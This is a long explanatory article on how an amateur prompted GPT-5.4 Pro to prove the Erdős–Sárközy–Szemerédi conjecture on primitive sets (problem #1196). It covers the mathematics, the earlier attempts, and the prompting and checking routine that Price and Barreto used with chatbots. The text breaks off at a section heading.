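# How Liam Price prompted GPT-5.4 Pro to solve Erdős problem #1196

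## The problem, the website and the model

On Monday 13 April 2026, Liam Price, a 23-year-old without university training in mathematics, gave ChatGPT an unsolved problem that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős and two colleagues had posed in 1966. The model he chose, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, returned a proof that turned out to be correct. According to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, this took one prompt, and Price knew nothing of the problem's history when he typed it in. He could not tell whether the answer was right, and he says in Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* that he lacks the mathematics to verify what chatbots give him. Mathematicians checked the proof for him, and in May he and seven co-authors, among them Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, released a paper built on the model's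 idea. It is less clear how to divide the credit, which could go to the prompt, the model, the people who read the output closely enough to see what was in it, or the problem itself, which Tao told Scientific American "was maybe easier than expected".

Price lives in southwest England and has not attended university, according to Castelvecchi's *Nature* feature *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (2026). Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) calls him an amateur from the US, but only in passing. Castelvecchi's account is more trustworthy because it names the region and describes how Price works. Quanta Magazine reports that Price studied "some math in college" and left before finishing. This need not contradict Castelvecchi, since a college in Britain is often a school for 16- to 18-year-olds. Price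 sent the proof to his friend Kevin Barreto, a second-year mathematics undergraduate at Cambridge. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem* reported that Barreto expected to join OpenAI's AI for Science team soon.

### Primitive sets and the Erdős sum

A primitive set is a set of whole numbers in which no member divides another. The primes form one, because a prime's only divisors are itself and 1. The numbers 6, 10 and 15 also form one, even though any two of them share a factor. The numbers 4, 6 and 12 don't, because 4 divides 12.

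*Primitive Sets and von Mangoldt Chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026), the paper that Price co-wrote, gives the whole numbers above x and up to 2x as a larger example. Any proper multiple of one of these numbers is at least twice as large, so it is greater than 2x. Another example is the set of numbers with exactly k prime factors, counting repeats. For k = 2, the set begins 4, 6, 9, 10, 14, 15. If one number divides a larger one, the larger has more prime factors, so neither of two different numbers with the same count can divide the other.

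Many primitive sets are infinite, and counting members is then no way to compare them. Erdős used a weighted total instead. Each member n contributes 1/(n log n), where log is the natural logarithm, and the Erdős sum of a primitive set A is the total of these contributions:

f(A) = sum of 1/(n log n) over all n in A

For the set 6, 10, 15 this gives

1/(6 log 6) + 1/(10 log 10) + 1/(15 log 15) ≈ 0.093 + 0.043 + 0.025 ≈ 0.161

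(The set whose only member is 1 has no Erdős sum, because log 1 is 0.)

The number 2 contributes 0.721 to the sum and 3 contributes 0.303, while a number near a million contributes less than a ten-millionth. The sum over all whole numbers from 2 to x still grows without bound, though very slowly, roughly like log log x. But Erdős proved in 1935 that the sums for primitive sets all stay below a single bound, and Jared Duker Lichtman, a mathematician at Stanford University, later proved that the primes have the largest sum of any primitive set, about 1.6366.

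### What problem #1196 asks

Much of that 1.6366 comes from 2, 3 and 5. Problem #1196 is about primitive sets without small numbers, in which every member is at least x, for some large x. Erdős, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi conjectured that the Erdős sum of such a set is at most 1 + o(1).

The symbol o(1) stands for an error that shrinks to zero as x grows. If the conjecture is true, then for any margin, say 0.01, there is a threshold such that no primitive set whose elements all exceed it has a sum above 1.01. The same threshold must work for every primitive set, but it may be extremely large, because o(1) doesn't specify how fast the error shrinks.

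A more informative version writes the error as O(1/log x), meaning at most some constant times 1/log x. The value of 1/log x is about 0.072 when x is a million and 0.036 when x is a million million, and squaring x always halves it. Such an error shrinks to zero as x grows, so a bound of 1 + O(1/log x) proves the conjecture and also limits how slowly the error can shrink. Alexeev and colleagues state their theorem in this stronger form, but they do not work out the constant, so the theorem gives no numerical bound for any particular x.

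Why 1? The primes are no guide here. Their sum is the largest when small numbers are allowed, but the primes beyond x have a sum of only about 1/log x, which dwindles to nothing. The sets that matter are the numbers with exactly k prime factors. The smallest of these is 2 multiplied by itself k times, so by raising k one can push the whole set beyond any x. And its Erdős sum hardly suffers. Alexeev and colleagues quote an earlier result that puts it at

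1 − (c + o(1)) k²/2^k, with c ≈ 0.0656

where the error o(1) now shrinks as k grows. Take k = 20. The smallest member is 1,048,576, and the main term of the formula puts the sum only about 0.000025 short of 1. Any proposed ceiling below 1 would therefore fail for large enough k.

This half of the question was already known. Before April 2026, nobody had proved that other sets of large numbers can't do better than 1. The best upper bound, due to Lichtman, was about 1.399.

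### Thomas Bloom's website and what it calls open

The number 1196 comes from erdosproblems.com, a site run by Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester. Erdős wrote more than 1,500 papers and left questions in many of them, as well as in letters. Bloom started gathering these questions in early 2023 for his own use, and had ChatGPT write the code for the site. A snapshot of the site from 17 October 2026, in *Erdős problems in the AI era*, has 1,221 problems, 576 resolved and 645 open.

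Bloom selects the problems he finds interesting, by a standard the site's FAQ calls "personal and subjective". He includes a problem if Erdős put it on one of his published lists or offered money for it, and it should usually make sense without the long technical paper around it. Some entries are other people's questions that Erdős liked and repeated.

"Open" on Erdős Problems means that Bloom knows of no solution. According to the notice on open entries, the status "reflects the current belief of the owner of this website", he may have missed some literature, and readers should search for themselves before they spend much effort. The standard label also means that no finite computation could resolve the problem, as with #1196, which concerns what happens as x grows without limit. Problems that a finite computation might resolve have different labels. Huschenbeth (2026), in *Open Erdös Problems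 Milestone*, a discussion among people who translate the problems into formal language, pointed out that the site also colours entries marked "verifiable" or "falsifiable" red, as open.

The warning about missed literature is serious. Between the start of 2024 and August 2025, the site moved 111 problems from open to solved, and according to Quanta Magazine, some of those had been solved years earlier without Bloom's knowledge. In January 2026, a team led by Google DeepMind reported on running its Gemini model on 700 open entries. The team had solutions to four problems and had found forgotten solutions to nine more. An AI system that "solves an open Erdős problem" may therefore have found a solution that was already in the literature.

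The risk that #1196 had already been solved was small. Lichtman, who had written his doctoral thesis on primitive sets, had tried to prove the conjecture and got stuck, and he would probably have known of an existing solution.

The label also doesn't indicate difficulty. Bloom has criticised the use of his list as a measure of AI progress. *FrontierMath Erdős*, his paper with Adamczewski, says that the problems "vary hugely in difficulty, importance" and the effort people have put into them, and that many of those AI has solved were obscure and needed only slight changes to well-known techniques. For a benchmark in August 2026, he picked the 68 open problems he thought were the most difficult and interesting. The benchmark gave five AI models $300 of computing per problem and required a fully formal proof. GPT-6 Astra, a much later OpenAI model than the one Price used, scored 3%, and the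 other four scored zero. People have disagreed about how difficult #1196 was compared with the other problems on Bloom's list.

Every problem has its own page, with a statement, Bloom's notes on what is known, and, since August 2025, a comment thread. Anyone with an account can post. Users can also record that they are working on a problem, find it tractable or difficult, or want a collaborator. Each thread ends with a warning that comments "are not verified for correctness". There is no referee, so a posted proof is checked only if a reader chooses to check it. The readers include Tao, who has commented often, and hobbyists. Price posted his proof on the site, and Bloom's page, *Erdős Problem #1196*, now credits the solution to "GPT-5.4 Pro (prompted by Price)" under the label "Proved (Lean)".

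Lean is a formal language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. A person or program must first rewrite the argument in Lean with every step spelled out, and a small core program then accepts or rejects the whole proof. People still have to check that the formal statement matches the original question, because Lean will also accept a correct proof of a different statement.

### GPT-5.4 Pro in April 2026

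OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March 2026, less than six weeks before Price used it, together with a cheaper model, GPT-5.4 Thinking. Both are general-purpose language models that reason at length before they answer, and Pro reasons for longer. ChatGPT shows the user only a summary of that reasoning. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe one of Pro's predecessors, o3-pro, as a version of o3 designed "to think longer" and answer more reliably. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4 Thinking, and GPT-5.4 Pro* (2026) presents the new Pro model as the choice for work where quality and depth matter more than speed. According to The Decoder, the model took about 80 minutes to solve Price's problem and another 30 to write the result up as a paper.

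The extra reasoning seems to matter most on hard mathematics. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* gives scores on FrontierMath, a collection of difficult problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. On the first three tiers, the Pro model scored 50.0% and plain GPT-5.4 scored 47.6%, but on the fourth and hardest tier they scored 38.0% and 27.1%. The problems have known answers, so the scores are only a rough guide to how a model will do on an unsolved one.

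Willison (2026), in *Introducing GPT‑5.4*, gives 31 August 2025 as the knowledge cutoff for both models. Bloom had catalogued nearly 1,000 problems by that month, which suggests that he added #1196 later and that his page on it was not in the model's training data. The conjecture itself, however, had been in print for decades.

GPT-5.4 Pro was expensive for a chatbot. In ChatGPT, only people on the Pro and Enterprise plans could select it. Programmers who used it directly paid $30 per million tokens of input and $180 per million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one), twelve times the rate for plain GPT-5.4. At that rate, an answer that used 100,000 tokens of output would cost $18. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for autumn 2026 list Pro subscriptions at $100, $200 and $500 a month, with the $500 plan new in September. Scientific American reported that an AI researcher who liked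 what Price and Barreto were doing had given each of them a subscription.

By 24 April, eleven days after Price's run, OpenAI had announced GPT-5.4 Pro's successor, GPT-5.5 Pro, alongside GPT-5.5. MacRumors' *OpenAI Debuts GPT-5.5 Claiming Agentic Coding and Research Gains* (2026) reported that OpenAI pitched the Pro version as a research partner for tougher questions. GPT-5.6 Sol followed on 9 July and GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, at first for a limited set of organisations. By October, ChatGPT's Pro setting ran on GPT-6 Astra. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which collects the company's announcements, records that OpenAI removed GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT on 14 October and released GPT-6.2 Astra for programmers in mid-November. Anyone who types Price's prompt into ChatGPT's Pro setting today is therefore testing a different model, which can look up the published proof.

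## What mathematicians had tried, 1935 to 2024

The study of primitive sets grew out of work on perfect and abundant numbers, which date back to ancient Greece. A number is perfect if its smaller divisors add up to the number itself, as 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, and abundant if they add up to more. *A proof of the Erdős primitive set conjecture* (Lichtman, 2022) recounts how Harold Davenport used advanced analysis to prove that the abundant numbers make up a definite share of the whole numbers, and how Erdős soon found an elementary proof. Erdős's proof used the perfect and abundant numbers that are not multiples of smaller perfect or abundant numbers. None of these divides another, and mathematicians began to study sets with this property, called primitive sets, for their own sake.

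### Erdős's argument of 1935

Erdős wanted to show that the Erdős sums of all primitive sets stay below one fixed number. His idea was to assign to each member of a set some of its multiples and compare the shares of the whole numbers that these multiples make up.

Let P be the largest prime factor of a member a. The numbers attached to a are a itself and every multiple of a whose extra prime factors are all at least P. Lichtman later named these the L-multiples of a. The largest prime factor of 6 is 3, so the extra prime factors can be anything except 2, and the L-multiples of 6 are 6, 18, 30, 42 and every twelfth number after that. For 10, the extra prime factors cannot include 2 or 3, so its L-multiples begin 10, 50, 70, 110. They make up one in every 30 whole numbers.

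In a primitive set, no two members share an L-multiple. Any number can be written as a list of primes in increasing order, so that 30 is 2, 3, 5. The list for an L-multiple of a starts with the primes of a, and the extra primes follow. If a number were an L-multiple of two members, its list would start with the primes of each, so the member with the shorter list would divide the other, and the set would not be primitive. For example, 30 is a multiple of 6, 10 and 15, but of these it is an L-multiple only of 6.

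Since there is no overlap, the shares add up to at most 1. For the set 6, 10, 15 they come to 1/12 + 1/30 + 1/45, or about 0.139.

It remains to relate a member's share to its term 1/(a log a) in the Erdős sum. The L-multiples of a are a times the numbers with no prime factor below P. Their share is 1/a times the product of (1 − 1/p) over all primes p below P. A theorem of Franz Mertens puts that product close to 1/(e^γ log P), where γ is Euler's constant, about 0.577, and e^γ is about 1.781. So

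share of a ≈ 1/(e^γ · a log P)

P is at most a, so log P is at most log a, and 1/(a log a) is therefore at most about e^γ times the share. The shares add up to at most 1, so the Erdős sum is at most about e^γ.

Erdős needed only some fixed bound, and mathematicians spent decades lowering it. In *The Erdős conjecture for primitive sets*, Lichtman and Pomerance (2018) report that Erdős and Zhang got 2.886 from the original argument and that Robin improved this to 2.77, both in unpublished work. In 1993 Erdős and Zhang reached 1.84 by another method. Clark then announced a bound of e^γ, but Lichtman and Pomerance judged the brief argument incomplete and proved the bound themselves for every primitive set. For sets of large numbers, the approximation error in Mertens's theorem vanishes in the limit, so their method gives a bound of e^γ + o(1) on the sums in #1196.

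### The date of the conjecture

Sources disagree about when Erdős, Sárközy and Szemerédi made the conjecture in #1196. The abstract of Alexeev and colleagues gives 1966. But the three mathematicians wrote two papers titled *On divisibility properties of sequences of integers*, and Alexeev and colleagues cite the first, from 1966, for a different question, #1217, about infinite sequences in which each number divides the next. For #1196 they cite the second, from a conference volume that they date to 1970 and Lichtman dates to 1968. The conference was probably held in 1968 and the volume printed in 1970, so 1968 is the better date for the conjecture.

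Erdős repeated the question in a 1980 survey, and Sárközy included it in a list of problems in 1997 and again in 2013.

### Lichtman's proof for the primes

Most of the progress came from work on another question of Erdős's, whether the primes have the largest Erdős sum of any primitive set. Zhang confirmed this in 1991 for sets whose members have at most four prime factors. Lichtman and his mentor Carl Pomerance tried to settle it by sorting the members of a set by their smallest prime factor. If the members with smallest prime factor p could never contribute more than p does on its own, for any p, then no set could beat the primes. The 1935 argument proves this for a given p whenever

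e^γ · (product of 1 − 1/q over all primes q below p) ≤ 1/log p

By Mertens's theorem, the ratio of the two sides tends to 1 as p grows. Lichtman and Pomerance checked that the inequality holds for every odd prime among the first 100 million primes. But it fails for 2 and for infinitely many larger primes. Lichtman wrote that this might suggest the conjecture was false, or at least out of reach without assuming other unproved conjectures.

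He proved it anyway, by tightening Erdős's estimate, which replaces log a by log P. This replacement changes nothing if a is prime, and very little if a is a huge prime times a small number. But if a is larger than P², then log a is more than twice log P, and the member contributes less than half of what Erdős estimated for it. The sets that remain a problem are therefore those with many composite numbers like 2 or 6 times an enormous prime. Lichtman showed that a primitive set cannot contain too many of them.

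To do so, Lichtman used the second-largest prime factor. Each composite member can be written as a = P · m, and Q is the largest prime factor of m. The argument applies when m is always below P^v, for some v between 0 and 1. Lichtman multiplied each a by all the numbers c whose prime factors lie between Q and Q^(1/√v), and proved that the L-multiples of all these products ac still do not overlap. The share of ac is the share of a divided by c, and the values of 1/c add up to about 1/√v. The shares of all the products add up to at most 1, so the shares of the original members add up to at most about √v. For example, if every m is below the fourth root of P, then v is 1/4 and the members' L-multiples cover at most about half of the whole numbers.

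A member with m equal to P^v has log a = (1 + v) log P, so its term in the Erdős sum is e^γ/(1 + v) times its share. The sum is largest when as much of the share as possible sits at small v, which means a total of √v up to each v. With u = √v, adding up the contributions gives

e^γ · (integral of 1/(1 + u²) from u = 0 to 1) = e^γ · π/4 ≈ 1.399

This is well below the primes' sum of about 1.6366, so Lichtman could handle the small numbers with explicit estimates. He found, for instance, that a primitive set without the number 2 always has a sum below 1.60. If the set contains 2, it has no other even members, and the sum over its odd members is at most the sum over the odd primes.

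The same calculation gave Lichtman his bound of 1.399 for #1196, but he no longer had the margin he had for the primes, where any bound sufficiently far below 1.6366 would have been enough. In #1196 the target is 1, and some sets have sums that approach 1, so a method that overestimates those sums by even one per cent cannot prove the conjecture.

### Why the largest prime was not enough

Erdős's argument works for any set in which no member is an L-multiple of another. Lichtman calls these sets L-primitive. This condition is weaker than primitivity, which requires that no member divides another. For example, the set {3, 6} is L-primitive but not primitive, because 3 divides 6, but the extra factor, 2, is smaller than 3, so 6 is not an L-multiple of 3.

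For L-primitive sets, the bound e^γ ≈ 1.781 is the best possible. Lichtman constructed L-primitive sets of arbitrarily large numbers whose sums come arbitrarily close to it. For each member a, with largest prime factor P, log a and log P are nearly equal, yet the sets' L-multiples cover almost all whole numbers. Erdős's argument therefore loses almost nothing at any step, and doing it more carefully could not have brought the bound for #1196 below 1.781. A better bound had to use some fact about primitive sets that is false for L-primitive ones.

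Lichtman did this with the second-largest prime, which lowered the bound to 1.399. He noted that a wider range for the multipliers c would improve the factor π/4, but that his proof did not allow one. The natural next step was to use the third-largest prime, then the fourth, and so on. Lichtman later wrote in the comment thread on Bloom's page that he had had this idea "for a long time". But with k primes, the integral above becomes an optimisation problem over k-dimensional integrals. The 2022 paper had solved the case k = 1, which Lichtman called trivial, and the general problem looked "quite complicated".

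Alexeev and colleagues also describe the older method as repeatedly dividing a number by its largest prime factor, so that 12 goes to 4, then 2, then 1. The numbers along this path, apart from 1, are exactly those of which 12 is an L-multiple, and a primitive set can contain at most one of them. They find this procedure implicit in much of the earlier work, from Erdős's 1935 paper to Lichtman's. Because each number has only one largest prime factor, the procedure gives a single path from each starting number, whereas the proof from GPT-5.4 Pro allows many.

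Another possible route was through a more general conjecture. In 2013 William Banks and Greg Martin predicted that the Erdős sum of the numbers with exactly k prime factors falls each time k increases by one. They also predicted that these numbers have the largest sum of any primitive set whose members all have at least k prime factors, even if one allows only certain primes as factors. Both predictions turned out to be false when 2 is among the allowed primes. Lichtman restated the second for odd primes only and observed that this version would imply #1196, but it was also unproved and covers far more sets.

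### The sums that approach 1

Mathematicians knew much more about the sets that make 1 the best possible bound. Lichtman proved in 2020 that the Erdős sum of the numbers with exactly k prime factors tends to 1 as k grows, and that it is smallest at k = 6. *On Erdős sums of almost primes* (Gorodetsky, Lichtman and Wong, 2023; journal publication 2024) gave the precise formula, in which the sum falls short of 1 by an amount proportional to k²/2^k. Classical methods had left an error of roughly 1/√k, which at k = 20 is thousands of times larger than that shortfall.

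Gorodetsky and colleagues also proved that the sums rise with k once k is large enough. The sums over odd numbers alone fall instead, towards 1/2. *Monotonicity of Erdős sums* (Padhi, 2026) has since shown that the full sums rise at every step from k = 6 and that the odd ones fall at every step.

A second proof by Gorodetsky and colleagues shows how much Erdős's argument loses on these sets. They write the sum for k prime factors as approximately e^γ times a weighted average of log P/log a, the ratio that Erdős had replaced by 1. As k grows, this average tends to 1/e^γ, about 0.56, which cancels the e^γ exactly. For a primitive set of large numbers, Lichtman's method could guarantee only that the corresponding total is at most π/4, about 0.79. Proving #1196 required lowering this bound to 0.56 for all such sets, including those with no regular structure. The 2024 result did not help with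 this because it concerns only one family of sets.

### Seven years on the problem

BBC News Mundo's *El matemático que llevaba 7 años trabajando en descifrar un enigma* (2026) reports that Lichtman had worked on #1196 for seven years. That would mean he started around 2019, when his paper with Pomerance appeared in a journal. He says he spent four years on the conjecture about the primes, against his mentors' advice. He also consulted many experts about #1196, including Pomerance and James Maynard, who won a Fields Medal in 2022 for his work on number theory.

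In the thread on Bloom's page, Lichtman wrote that he had been "periodically asking" Noam Brown at OpenAI and, more recently, Freddie Manners at Google DeepMind. The results were "mixed" for small k, so these attempts seem to have concerned his many-dimensional integrals rather than the conjecture as Erdős and his colleagues stated it. Lichtman does not say how much of this work, if any, the companies' models did.

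This history is good evidence that #1196 was hard for someone who knew the subject well, but weaker evidence that mathematicians in general had tried and failed to solve it. Lichtman wrote in 2022 that "not much has been proven in this direction until very recently", and the bound of 1.399 was his own. Few people seem to have worked on the conjecture for most of the time since 1968, although it was in print, and nearly all those who made progress on primitive sets built on the same argument from 1935.

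## How Price and Barreto worked before April 2026

By the time Price tried #1196, he and Barreto had spent about four months giving Erdős problems to chatbots. Users of Bloom's website had become suspicious of AI solutions, mainly because of an incident in October 2025.

### The announcement of October 2025

One evening that month, Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, was browsing the site and noticed that #339 looked too easy to still be open. Howlett (2026) reports in *AI uncovers solutions to Erdős problems, moving closer to transforming math* that Sawhney would normally have searched Google for a forgotten solution, but this time he asked ChatGPT, which gave him a reference. He and Mark Sellke, a mathematician who had gone on leave to work for OpenAI, then used ChatGPT to find published solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11.

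Such solutions are easy to miss. Sawhney and Sellke (2025), in their part of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, recall that Sawhney thought about #490 as a graduate student before he learned that Szemerédi had solved it in 1976. Szemerédi's paper had a title that could fit hundreds of others, "On a problem of P. Erdős".

OpenAI announced the finds as solutions to unsolved problems, and on 17 October Bloom publicly objected. Smithsonian Magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years* quotes him as calling the claim a "dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had only found papers he didn't know of. He thought the searching itself was useful. GPT-5 also produced a new idea for one problem, #848, and Sawhney and Sellke combined it with suggestions from three commenters on the site to finish the proof. But most of what OpenAI had announced was a literature search,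 and anyone who claimed an AI solution after that could expect other users to look for an earlier one.

### Random problems and a free chatbot

Price and Barreto, both in their early twenties, had become friends that summer on a Discord server about AI, according to Quanta Magazine. Barreto took up the Erdős problems in November, at first without AI. He told Varsity, Cambridge's student newspaper, that he had seen a partial solution by Aristotle, the startup Harmonic's system for writing proofs in Lean. He thought there might be easy problems left that an undergraduate could solve. By early December he had solved one in number theory on his own and had a partial result on another. Tao congratulated him on the site.

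Barreto failed his first-year exams and got a lower second when he resat them. But he had been reading new research in analytic number theory since he was 17, so one of the two could follow a proof in #1196's field.

In December they began giving ChatGPT batches of problems. Scientific American reports that they used the free version and picked the problems at random from Bloom's site. An AI researcher later gave each of them a Pro subscription to encourage their "vibe mathing". The term plays on "vibe coding", which means having an AI write software and judging it by whether it seems to work, without reading the code. Barreto was using GPT-5.2 Pro, a model for paying customers, by 4 January, so the gift probably came around the new year.

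### The routine

Price and Barreto noticed early on that GPT-5.2 made little progress if they told it that nobody knew the answer. Barreto told Quanta Magazine that they learned to prompt it by "gaslighting it into thinking the problem is easier than it actually is". One plausible reason this helped is that most text about open problems surveys what is known and stops there, and a model trained on such text may do the same. However, their evidence is their own experience, and they don't seem to have published a comparison of the two kinds of prompt on the same problems.

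When the model returned a proof, Price pasted it into a new chat and asked for a check. The new chat contained no record of the earlier reasoning, so the model had to judge the proof from its text alone. If it found a mistake, Price repeated the process until he had what looked like a workable solution. Castelvecchi describes both Price and Barreto using this loop, and says they continued until ChatGPT reported that the proof looked correct. Price ran the loop by hand, while AI companies automate similar loops with programs they call harnesses or scaffolds.

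A clean report from the model is weak evidence that a proof is correct. Castelvecchi notes that language models miss many errors and report some that don't exist. The loop makes missed errors a bigger problem because it stops at the first favourable answer. If each check independently has a one-in-five chance of missing a certain flaw, and the repairs never fix it, there is an 89% chance that at least one of the first ten checks will come back clean.

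As the last step, Price passed promising answers to Barreto, who could read them, run them through Aristotle to get a proof in Lean, post them on the site, or find a mathematician willing to look at them. Bloom complained to Quanta Magazine about users who post papers of 100 to 200 pages that an AI has written and checked but no human has read.

The routine could take a long time. In the comment thread for #1196, Price mentioned that #851 had taken more than 20 continuations and perhaps 15 to 20 hours of reasoning, which is 11 to 15 times as long as the 80-minute run that solved #1196.

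#851 concerns numbers that are the sum of a power of 2 and another number n. If n has to be prime, a positive share of all whole numbers have this form, but a positive share of the odd numbers don't. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 851*, a page from its collection of conjectures in formal language, gives the question: for any ε > 0, is there a limit r such that the sums 2^k + n, where n has at most r prime divisors, make up at least a share 1 − ε of the whole numbers? In other words, can one reach 99% of them, or 99.9%, by allowing n a few more prime divisors?

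### Problems #333, #728 and #205

The pair's first apparent success was #333, a question about sums of sets of integers. GPT-5.2 produced a proof without human help, according to Varsity, and Aristotle translated it into Lean. Early on Christmas morning, Barreto posted it on Bloom's site as what he believed was the first solution by a language model alone to an Erdős problem that no human had solved. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper. The Lean check could not have caught this, because it tests whether a proof is correct, not whether it is new. Barreto admitted the mistake and asked everyone on the site to search the literature harder. "As someone who has fallen for this twice now, it's quite gut-wrenching," he wrote, in a post that Quanta Magazine quotes.

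#728 went better. It is about factorials (5! is 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120), and it asks how large a + b − n can be if

a! · b! divides n! · (a + b − n)!

For example, a = 5, b = 3 and n = 6 work, because a + b − n = 2 and 5! · 3! = 720 divides 6! · 2! = 1440. Sothanaphan (2026), in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, describes how the problem was solved. On 4 January 2026 Barreto announced a Lean proof that Aristotle had built from an informal argument by GPT-5.2 Pro. But the problem as stated on the site was vague, and without some limit on a and b there are easy examples with a huge a + b − n. Users discussed what Erdős must have meant and agreed that Barreto had only a partial result. The next day he asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be extended to the version they had settled on. The response was yes, and on 6 January Aristotle produced a formal proof.

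The theorem says that a + b − n can be as large as any chosen multiple of log n, for infinitely many n, even if a and b must both stay well below n. The proof takes n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k, which turns the question into whether

C(m + k, k) divides C(2m, m)

where C(r, s) is the number of ways to choose s things from r. In the example m is 3 and k is 2, and 10 divides 20. For the division to work in general, the second number must contain every prime at least as many times as the first does. A theorem of Ernst Kummer gives the count for C(2m, m): the prime p appears as many times as one has to carry when adding m to itself in base p. (In base 2, 3 is written 11, and 11 + 11 takes two carries. Sure enough, 20 = 2 × 2 × 5.) So the proof looks for an m that produces many carries in base p for every prime p up to 2k. It must also avoid any m for which one of the numbers m + 1 to m + k is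 divisible by an unusually high power of such a prime. A count of the numbers from M to 2M shows that, once M is large, too few of them fail these tests to use up the whole range, so a suitable m exists.

A user called KoishiChan, who had often found older solutions to problems that AI was supposed to have solved, searched for one to #728 and found none. But similar techniques had been used before. In 2015, Pomerance used carries and the near-random behaviour of digits to prove that, for each fixed k, n + k divides C(2n, n) for almost all n. When users of the site asked him about the new proof, he replied that modifying his own argument should give a similar result, using a lemma that turned out to be identical to one in the AI's proof. He then wrote this up and got slightly stronger bounds. Sothanaphan still describes #728 as the first Erdős problem that people regard as fully solved by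 AI on its own, and Tao vouched for this. But people had to decide which question the model should answer, and Barreto then had to prompt it again with that question.

Sothanaphan, a software engineer, wrote the readable version with a lot of help from ChatGPT. According to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*, Tao found the text "still somewhat clunky and 'AI' in feel", but thought that after some cleaning up it was close to an acceptable standard for a research paper. AI also solved #729 and #401 within the week, and both follow from modifications of the same argument.

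Another result from these weeks was a negative answer to #205. Erdős had asked whether every large enough number n is a power of 2 plus some m with fewer than log log m prime factors, counting repeats. *Open-access mathematical research insights*, which copied the entry from Bloom's site on 14 January, credits the answer to "Barreto and Leeham, using ChatGPT and Aristotle". Leeham is apparently Price's username. They proved that for infinitely many n, whichever power of 2 below n one subtracts, the remainder has at least some constant times

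(log n / log log n)^(1/2)

prime factors. This grows much faster than log log n. For a number of about 4,300 digits, log log n is about 9 and the square root is about 33, before one multiplies by the constant.

Castelvecchi writes that some of the pair's earlier Erdős solutions reworked techniques from the existing literature. That is certainly true of #728.

### Will Brian's hypergraph problem

After GPT-5.4 Pro came out in March, Price and Barreto used it on a problem from outside Bloom's list. The problem came from Epoch AI's benchmark FrontierMath: Open Problems, which consists of research questions that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve, unlike the FrontierMath tiers, whose problems have known answers. Will Brian, an associate professor at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte, had contributed the problem, a conjecture from a 2019 paper he wrote with Paul Larson.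 Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that Brian and Larson had failed to prove it then and in several attempts since.

A hypergraph is a set of points, called vertices, and a collection of groups of those points, called edges. Brian's problem involves choosing some of the edges and counting the vertices that lie in exactly one chosen edge. For example, with three vertices and the edges {1, 2} and {1, 3}, choosing either edge alone gives a count of 2. Choosing both also gives 2, because vertex 1 lies in both edges and isn't counted. So a hypergraph can have three vertices, each in some edge, without any choice of edges giving a count above 2.

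H(n) is the largest number of vertices a hypergraph can have if every vertex lies in some edge and no choice of edges gives a count above n. The known lower bound for H(n) was a sequence k_n that starts with k_1 = 1. To get each later term, one splits n into two whole numbers that are equal or differ by 1, then adds the terms for both numbers and the smaller number itself. This gives k_2 = 3 and k_4 = 8. For n = 15, the split is 7 and 8, and the bound is 16 + 20 + 7 = 43. The task was to beat k_n by a constant factor, starting no later than n = 15, and to supply a program that builds the hypergraphs.

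Epoch AI's *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs* gives Brian's estimates of the problem's difficulty, made before anyone had solved it. He thought that about ten mathematicians knew the problem well, that five to ten had seriously tried to solve it, and that an expert would need one to three months. He rated a solution "moderately interesting" and good enough for a standard specialist journal.

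Price and Barreto were the first to get a solution, and Geby Jaff got one from an AI shortly afterwards. Brian confirmed the pair's solution. He had wondered whether the model's approach might be possible, but it had "seemed hard to work out". He thought the new construction removed an inefficiency from the old one and matched the structure of the known upper bound. He planned to write it up for publication and offered Price and Barreto co-authorship. *FrontierMath Ramsey Hypergraphs in Lean*, a formal version of the result, lists them as "prompters".

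The choice of model seems to have mattered more here than Price and Barreto's way of prompting. Epoch AI later ran the problem through its own testing program, four times per model, without either of them. Plain GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved it twice and Claude Opus 4.6 solved it once, though Epoch did not check whether these models could also write out a full proof of the general result. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 Thinking never solved it. With only four tries, a model that succeeds a quarter of the time would still fail every one 32% of the time, but these three older models failed all 12 tries between them. The results are a fairly good answer to one reader of Epoch AI's announcement, who thought the skill lay in finding the right sequence of prompts and compared the case to Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from the people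 around it.

### How often they failed

Neither Price nor Barreto seems to have published how many problems they tried or how many runs failed. Adamczewski and Bloom write that AI solutions to open problems so far "fall short of a systematic study of AI capabilities", and this applies to the pair's record too.

Other people's success rates give some idea of the missing number. In a database of AI attempts at Erdős problems kept by Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven, one to two per cent succeeded, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*. Quanta Magazine reported that a Google DeepMind team announced in May 2026 that its best agent had solved 9 of 353 open problems, or about 2.5%, for a few hundred dollars each. If Price and Barreto succeeded about as often as the attempts in the database, they would have needed 50 to 100 attempts for each success. They worked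 in batches and chose problems at random, so they may well have made that many. A success rate of one in a hundred would mean that their results depended largely on persistence and the choice of problem, while one in five would suggest that they had found an unusually good way to prompt.

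## 13 April 2026: the prompt, the run and the write-up

According to Castelvecchi, Price was at home when he gave #1196 to GPT-5.4 Pro. He had no special reason to pick it. "I was just doing Erdős problems as I do sometimes," he told Scientific American. He didn't know what the problem was, let alone its history.

### The afternoon in order

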